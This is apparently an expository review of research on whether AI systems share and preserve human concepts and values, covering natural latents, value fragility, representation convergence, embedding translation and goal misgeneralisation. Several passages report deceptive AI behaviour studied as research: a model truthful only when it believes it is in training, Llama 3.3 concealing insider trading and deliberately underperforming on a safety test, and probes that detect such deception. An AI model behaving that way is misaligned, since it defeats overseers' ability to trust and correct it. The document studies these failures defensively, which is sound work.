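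The Alignment Research Center now hopes to explain step by step why a neural network behaves as it does. Such an explanation might show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the center's executive director describes two bets behind this plan. The first, which the director thinks is very likely true, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second, which the director gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. The director gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

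Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if a question referred to nothing in the AI's model. So before training a translator, it would help to know which concepts can be translated.

### A guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identified conditions under which one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains her concept. Suppose Alice and Bob both have models of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob with a latent variable Λ_B, which may be completely different. The theorem uses three conditions:

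- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: once we know the latent variable, neither part tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the latent variable from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy. For two separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. We can calculate it from the particles in either region, and once we know it, learning the exact motions of the particles in one region gives us practically no further information about those in the other.

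The theorem applies when Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both of their latents mediate. Alice can then guarantee that her latent, Λ_A, is a function of Bob's, Λ_B, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if Λ_A is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Alice's latent is the temperature and we know the value of Bob's latent. Because Bob's latent mediates, the two regions are independent given its value, and so are the temperatures calculated from each. But the two temperatures always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. (If each had an even chance of being 20 or 30 degrees, they would disagree half the time.) So Bob's latent determines the temperature, even if Bob has never thought about temperature.

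Wentworth and Lorell show that the condition is also necessary by considering a model in which Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This model satisfies mediation trivially, because once Bob knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If Alice's guarantee covers this model, her latent must be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ alone as well. Her latent is therefore redundant, and it mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

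The first half of the argument used only the redundancy of Alice's latent, so redundancy is the condition to check when asking whether something Alice values will translate. That thing need not explain everything the two parts have in common, as long as Bob's latent does.

Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also calculate how errors add up. In their example, a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The median is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median as the first.

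They measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the first. The theorem adds the error in mediation to twice the error in redundancy, so someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

about the first median. A more careful calculation lowers this limit to 0.058.

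Almost all of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For a fair coin, knowing the bias doesn't help predict the median. So a translation can be excellent on average but useless in a few cases, which matters if an AI can choose the cases.

### Reading happiness like a temperature

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, whereas people want help from AIs that predict better than they do. Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so Alice could choose two parts of the world that she already predicts well, such as two stretches of ordinary video from the vault. But then the guarantee would cover diamonds only in ordinary video, and not in a hidden theft that the AI considers possible and Alice does not.

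Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data. The colour of a bicycle is redundant if we divide a photograph of it into small patches, because we can see the colour in each one. If we instead separate the photograph into its red, green and blue components, no single component determines the colour. Similarly, we learn little about a die's bias from one roll but can estimate it well from 500, so the bias is approximately natural if we divide 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500.

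The things people value may not be redundant in this way. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose we have a recording of Greta's voice at lunch and her diary entry for the same day. If each one alone always revealed whether she was happy that day, any model that explained the connection between them would determine her happiness. But Greta can sound cheerful while grieving, so the recording doesn't always reveal whether she is happy. Wentworth stressed in his essay on pointers that values depend on what is happening inside things that look the same, such as a smile that might be a grimace.

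The two parts need not be things that people can perceive, so we could use two regions of Greta's brain. That might be more reliable, but Alice has no detailed expectations about brain activity that could agree with Bob's. Average happiness across a country is a better candidate, because two large groups of people would give nearly the same average, much like two batches of rolls. But this requires a way to measure each person's happiness, and it doesn't help the woman who cares about her brother.

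Fairness is even harder, because it is often a relation between the parts. If two sisters inherit money and one receives £50,000, her share alone doesn't show whether the division was fair. We could instead use the opinions of two relatives as the parts. If the relatives always agree, any model that explains their agreement determines their shared opinion. But the human simulator also reports this sort of opinion about fairness, and a dishonest executor could have deceived both relatives about the size of the estate.

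One critic similarly distinguishes "tree", which probably occurs in many kinds of mind, from "happiness", which may be much less natural for a mind unlike ours. Nobody has proved this, and experiments on trained systems may show more overlap than the theorem guarantees. Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

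### Whether human concepts have a true boundary

The reporter in the vault had to extend people's answers from easy cases to hard ones. One response to the 2021 report examined what would follow if someone built a method for this. It defined an *automated ontology identifier* as a method that takes correct answers to a yes-or-no question in a set of easy cases and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

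These requirements are enough to let us run the method repeatedly, because each new "yes" is correct and we can add it to the training data for the next run. If we can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next step, the process stops only when the reporters together answer every case correctly.

According to the response, this is suspicious. Suppose surgical robots could turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The physical change is the same in both cases, but people want different things from dogs and diamonds. A reporter that always applied "healthy" and "diamond" correctly to new cases would need to account for this, but its training data contained only plain facts about easy cases.

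Critics replied that the argument shifts from questions with objective answers to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and a planner could avoid them by keeping the diamond somewhere that everyone would call safe. This reply seems right for the vault, where the most worrying cases have clear answers that people can't see.

It is less convincing for the dog. The reporter would have to recognise that mirror reversal makes it doubtful whether the dog is still "healthy", while moving the dog across the room does not, and this already requires some knowledge of why people care about health. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to mark the case as ambiguous.

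The response did not prove that such an identifier is impossible, or show that the repeated process would ever reach every case. One commenter thought the process might stop at a larger set of cases that clearly follow from the easy ones. Such an identifier could still be very useful, provided it could detect where to stop.

### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

People can also mislead an AI about their values by misjudging what it has done. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. A program that treats this as approval of what the hand actually did will learn to stop in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating it as approval of what the evaluators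 believed the hand did.

They describe an evaluator's ontology as a set of *features*, such as "the hand has grasped the ball". For each feature i, let λᵢ be its strength in what really happened, εᵢ the strength she believes it had after watching the video, and Rᵢ how much she values it. The true value of what happened and the score she gives it are then

True value = Σ λᵢ · Rᵢ

Her score = Σ εᵢ · Rᵢ

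If the program knows her beliefs, it can use her scores to solve for the values R, then apply them to what really happens.

Suppose a cleaning robot should leave a room tidy and a vase unbroken. After watching one video, an evaluator believes it did both and gives it 5 points. Tidiness could be worth 5 points and the unbroken vase 0, or tidiness 2 and the vase 3. After a second video, she believes the room is tidy but the vase is broken, and gives 2 points. Only the second pair of values fits both scores. It doesn't matter whether the vase in the second video actually broke, as long as the program correctly represents her belief that it did. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

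The drawback is that the program needs a complete list of the features a person thinks in and a record of her beliefs about them, and nobody has either. Lang and Forré show that the program can instead use a different set of features, provided a linear translation turns them into hers in a way that fits her beliefs about each observation. The program's model must also leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest that large pretrained AI models might supply suitable features, but their work is theoretical and they present this as a preliminary proposal.

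In the vault, such a program could learn from accurate videos that the evaluator values the diamond and not the picture of it. To use this when a thief has faked the video, the program would still need the true λ (whether the diamond is there), which the direct translator was supposed to supply. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs therefore keeps her mistakes from distorting the values the AI learns, but the AI still has to find her concepts in its own model.

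### How good the translation has to be

De Blanc's map and the natural-latent theorem both allow approximate translations. Whether an approximation is good enough depends partly on how hard the AI optimises. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI's value function as *catastrophic* if pursuing it with ever greater power always drives human value towards its minimum. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, and two trains will collide if both turn.

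| Switch settings | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is wrong about only one of the four settings, but it will choose that one. Cross and colleagues prove that in any world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a single error can be enough to cause a catastrophe. People who consider many states perfect are safer. If 200 of 1,000 states are perfect and people distinguish at least three levels of value, a function must be wrong about at least 201 states to cause a catastrophe, because it must misjudge every perfect state and overrate a terrible one.

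When states vary continuously, no standard of average accuracy is strict enough to rule out catastrophe. However small an error we tolerate, and however rarely we let the AI exceed it, some catastrophic function will meet the standard, such as one that matches human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst possible state. The average uncertainty in Carol's example had the same weakness. It was small even though the translation failed completely for fair coins.

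An AI can also understand every concept and still misjudge how much each one matters. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant AI that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. It might sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible, even though its owners wanted a compromise. Their theorem concerns efficient outcomes, where the AI can improve one attribute only by worsening another. Wrong trade-offs can reduce human value to a given level or lower only if some efficient outcome is that bad. If people would accept every efficient outcome, the AI only needs to understand the concepts and know that more of each is better.

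These results show that catastrophic functions exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues expect that under a strict standard, the most natural functions would serve people well. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions, and a function with a spike at the worst state seems far from simple. But as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody has worked out the right language for a trained network.

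Cross and colleagues recommend considering designs that optimise less, such as the *quantilizer* that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, which chooses at random from the best-rated fraction of its options. Suppose an AI has 1,000 plans, whose true values run evenly from 0 to 0.999, and it mistakes the worst plan for the best. If it maximises, it will choose that plan and get 0. If it picks at random from its 100 top-rated plans, it has a 1% chance of choosing that plan and gets 0.94 on average. But if the misjudged plan is a disaster worth −1,000, the quantilizer averages about −9, while choosing at random from all 1,000 plans averages −0.5. The quantilizer does worse because the AI's mistaken rating puts the disaster in the top 100, which makes it ten times as likely to be chosen.

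## Do trained systems share and keep human concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which a concept must translate, but it doesn't show whether networks trained on real data have concepts like ours. Experiments on trained systems can help, though they test different things. If two AIs both group pictures of smiling people together, they *share a representation* to that extent. If a program can take one AI's internal state for a picture and find the matching state in the other, it has made a *successful translation*. But if someone wants people to be happy and her AI pays them to smile, the AI has not *preserved her value*, however well it represents smiles. Most of the evidence concerns shared representation.

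### Which things a network treats as similar

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*. Two networks' embeddings may differ in length and in what each number represents, so Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared which inputs each network places close together instead of comparing the numbers directly. For each input, they found the k nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the share that the two sets have in common. If three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, that input scores 0.3. The networks' score is the average over all inputs.

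Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. Those that succeeded at more visual tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours (the items it represented as most similar) matched those of the vision models. The score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were shared, though this is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

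They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and suggested three causes. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument about networks that learn which observations occur together. Such a network can end up measuring the similarity of a and b, apart from a constant, by

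log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Suppose 10% of scenes contain a dog, 5% contain a lead and 4% contain both. Dogs and leads occur together eight times as often as they would if they were unrelated. If every photograph and caption recorded its scene completely, a network trained on the photographs would learn the same ratio as one trained on the captions.

Real captions leave things out, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them. Huh and colleagues point out that words may fail to convey what a solar eclipse is like, and that no picture obviously means "I believe in the freedom of speech". Many things people value, such as fairness and consent, are also hard to show in a picture.

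Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together, once in pictures and once in text. Both sets of estimates roughly matched the way people perceive colours. This is a good sign, but colour is a favourable case because people's judgments of it are easy to measure and vary along only a few dimensions. Huh and colleagues also warn that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could produce convergence, and that a system designed for one narrow task might not converge.

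### Corrections for the size of a network

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, many measures give unrelated embeddings a positive similarity score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to match well by chance.

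To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole search for the best layers. They set a threshold t that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score s to

(s − t) / (1 − t)

with anything below the threshold counting as zero. A score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.03 becomes 0.13.

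Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One standard measure, which compares all the similarities between items at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near which, but not on the overall geometry.

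*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour scores are local and ignore distances, whereas the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it found the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all 1,024 items, then counted the links that two networks share, regardless of length. On the same 204 pairs, this measure also rose with the models' ability, and it ranked the pairs in almost the same order as the neighbour score (a correlation of 0.968).

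You and colleagues then gave shared links and neighbours less weight when the two networks disagreed about the distance. At a moderate setting, where a 10% disagreement cuts the weight to 0.39, the average local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%. A stricter test necessarily lowers the scores, but the tendency of more capable models to agree more also weakened. The networks seem to agree fairly well about which things are related, but much less about how closely they are related.

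Similarity between embeddings would be a weak basis for carrying over a utility function, because the distance between two embeddings isn't a difference in utility. An AI that had to weigh a small loss of privacy against a large gain in safety, for example, would need to know more than that the two options resemble certain others.

### Fine distinctions

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes the most serious criticism of the evidence. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so a vision model and a language model will both pick it. In a larger collection, the two models can make different choices that are both reasonable. For example, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

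Koepke and colleagues took the original pictures and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

| Neighbours compared | Score among 1,024 items | Score among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so agreement was still possible at that size. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of items, agreement between vision and language models was stable. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. The study by You and colleagues used the original 1,024 pairs, so the global links it found may also reflect these broad categories.

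Koepke and colleagues tested whether agreement between vision and language models is low only because short captions omit details. They used descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions increased agreement, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models.

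They also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models. It did not continue when they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the average of those scores did. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to the models' original training in predicting text. This part of the criticism is less decisive because they held the vision models fixed, and improving both kinds of model together might raise their agreement further.

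Researchers also disagree about what a high score would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence of convergence as overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a stronger account of what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation.

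All these comparisons test shared representation, mostly between machines. They make it fairly likely that a capable AI distinguishes people from furniture. But a person's values often depend on details within a category, such as whether a smile is sincere or whether a patient understood the form she signed. The agreement between vision and language is weakest at that level.

### Translation without a dictionary

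If two networks arrange the same things in a similar shape, it may be possible to translate between them without any examples of matching items. Similarly, we can line up two unlabelled photographs of the night sky, one of them rotated, by matching the shapes of the constellations. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used a similar approach to translate between networks that turn passages of text into embeddings.

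Their program maps each network's embeddings into a common space, and from there into the other network's space. It learned from two sets of embeddings, each made from a million passages, with no passage in both sets. Training rewarded it for meeting these conditions:

- A translated embedding should be hard to tell apart from a real embedding in the target network.
- An embedding that goes to the other network's space and back should return to where it started.
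- Passages that are close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the target network's own embedding of the same passage. It was 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Some of these matches are unremarkable, because three of the five networks were built on the same underlying model and their embeddings usually matched without translation. For networks built on different models, translation raised the match rate from chance level to at least 82%.

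The translation was surprisingly successful, but it became much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%, and never exceeded 60% between networks built on different models. Translations could fail even when their average similarity to the correct embeddings was high. Between one pair of networks, that average was 0.85 on medical records (1 would be perfect), yet only 8% of translations were closest to the right patient's record. An AI that acts in new circumstances will often face material unlike its training data, so this failure matters more for its users than the success on ordinary text.

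Translation to and from CLIP, a network trained on both pictures and text, was weaker still, with accuracies between 0% and 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. Removing any one of several components from the method reduced accuracy for one pair of networks from 91% to zero.

Even a perfect translation of this kind would only match one network's summary of human writing to another's. If both networks placed "she agreed" and "she gave in" close together, the translation could exactly reproduce their failure to distinguish the two. The experiment also didn't have any system act on the translated embeddings, so it doesn't test whether translation preserves value.

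### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

Translation can also go from a machine to people. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself rather than from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for concepts that human players don't use, and chose positions that illustrate them. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2025.

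Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried a new set. All four improved. Four players are too few to show how well the method works in general, and practice could explain some of the gain. Still, the result is evidence that people can understand some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts.

The experiment tests translation in a setting where values play little part. AlphaZero and the grandmasters both play to win, and the rules define winning. A grandmaster who learns when to give up a piece for a long-term advantage has learned a better way to pursue the same goal. But if an AI taught a doctor a new distinction between two kinds of consent, the doctor might understand it perfectly and still have to decide whether both kinds count as valid consent.

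### What a model represents when its answer is wrong

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues devised a test for solutions to the diamond-in-the-vault problem, in which an AI has to report what it knows. They trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. These "quirky" models could answer correctly in other contexts, so the researchers could check whether the correct answer was still inside the model when the output was wrong.

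They looked for it with a *probe*, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen true statement would score higher than a randomly chosen false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in this measure between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train it. For example, if the model's own answers scored 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.4 with Bob, a probe that recovered 75% of the gap would score about 0.78 with Bob.

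In that respect, the probe translates what the model represents into an answer people can use. But Mallen and colleagues had planted the mistakes and knew the right answers. A probe might also work like the human simulator and read what a truthful person would say, which matched the truth in these tests.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on less artificial behaviour. They trained the probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then applied them to Llama 3.3, an open language model, when it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, a probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this too weak to be a robust defence.

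Unlike a translator, a probe for deception may show that something is wrong with an answer about the diamond without showing where the diamond is. Even an AI that honestly reports everything it represents could pursue the wrong goal.

### When a coin and a wall come apart

Testing whether a system has preserved a value requires examining what the system does. In the best-known example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The agent kept its abilities but did not pursue the goal its designers intended, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. The mistake became much less common when even a small share of the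 training levels had the coin somewhere else.

Stuart Armstrong calls the underlying problem *model splintering*. Features that occurred together in the old setting no longer do so in a new one, so it becomes unclear how to apply a concept that relied on all of them. His remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept as people would want. An agent could start by listing several goals that fit its training equally well, such as getting the coin and reaching the end, and notice when they diverge. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues reported that an agent using a concept extrapolation algorithm solved the CoinRun problem without new reward information in the changed levels.

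This is evidence about preserved value in a small world, but CoinRun is an easy case. An agent that is unsure which goal is right can satisfy both by collecting the coin and then running to the end. That isn't possible when the goals conflict. For example, if "happy" splinters into how cheerful someone feels and how well her life is going, an AI may have to sacrifice one for the other.

A 2025 paper by Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues addresses the problem by changing which levels the agent trains on. Suppose one level in a thousand has the coin away from the end, and reaching the coin is worth 1. An agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.001 per level on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But in that one level its *regret*, how far it falls short of the best possible score, is 1. A method that searches for levels with high regret will find that level and train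 on it more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can come close to the best average score, but not to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the best policy.

This works only if training can produce a level where the features don't occur together, and the designers already have a reward that gives the right answer there. They had such a reward for coins, but would not have had one for whether a mirror-image dog is healthy.

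Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that capable AI systems will cause such splits themselves. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it gives clear explanations, and it then becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean giving clear explanations or giving accurate ones, and the training never distinguished the two. Likewise, someone may explicitly approve an action only because she has come to trust an assistant that benefits from her trust. She consented if "consent" meant explicit approval, but perhaps not if it meant an unmanipulated choice.

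Spizzirri thinks that collecting more preferences won't solve this, because people will express them in the old vocabulary. That seems too pessimistic, since people who notice that explanations can be clear but false can ask for faithful ones. His argument is stronger against its main target, systems whose values stay fixed after training. But it relies on hypothetical examples, so it doesn't show how often real systems will split a concept harmfully.

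### A person's simplified map

An AI can also get someone's values wrong by assuming that she thinks in its concepts, a problem Sunayana Rane and colleagues studied in 2023. As when it misjudges her decision rule, the AI explains her behaviour incorrectly, but here it is wrong about what she takes into account.

Suppose Greta walks ten minutes to one bakery when another is three minutes away through a gap in a wall. Without the gap, the second bakery would be fifteen minutes away. A program that assumes she has the gap in mind will infer that the first bakery is worth at least seven minutes' more walking to her. But perhaps she pictures the wall as solid. Then her choice shows only that she doesn't prefer the second bakery by more than five minutes' walking.

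| What Greta's map contains | What her choice implies about the first bakery |
|---|---|
| A wall with a gap | Better by at least 7 minutes' walking |
| A solid wall | At most 5 minutes' walking worse |

Under the first interpretation, a robot that fetches her bread and knows about the gap would always go to the first bakery. Under the second, it might find that she would be happier with bread from the other bakery.

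Rane and colleagues propose that the program should estimate her concepts and her values together:

P(values, concepts | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values, concepts) · P(values) · P(concepts)

They showed that a program that ignores a person's simplified concepts can make systematic mistakes about her values, and that estimating her concepts and values together can reduce these mistakes. They also ran an experiment in which people watched an agent's behaviour and judged what explained it. The participants took account of the agent's concepts, much as the joint model does.

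Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to testing whether a machine can learn the values of a person whose concepts differ from its own. But the human experiment tested how people interpret an agent, not whether a machine recovered the participants' own values. The program also needs a list of concepts the person might be using, and behaviour that helps to tell those concepts apart.

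The gap in the wall affects only how Greta gets her bread. If her simplified concept were part of what she wants, as Nora's idea of owning a car was before she knew about fuel, a program could infer the concept correctly and still not know what Greta would want once she learned to make finer distinctions.
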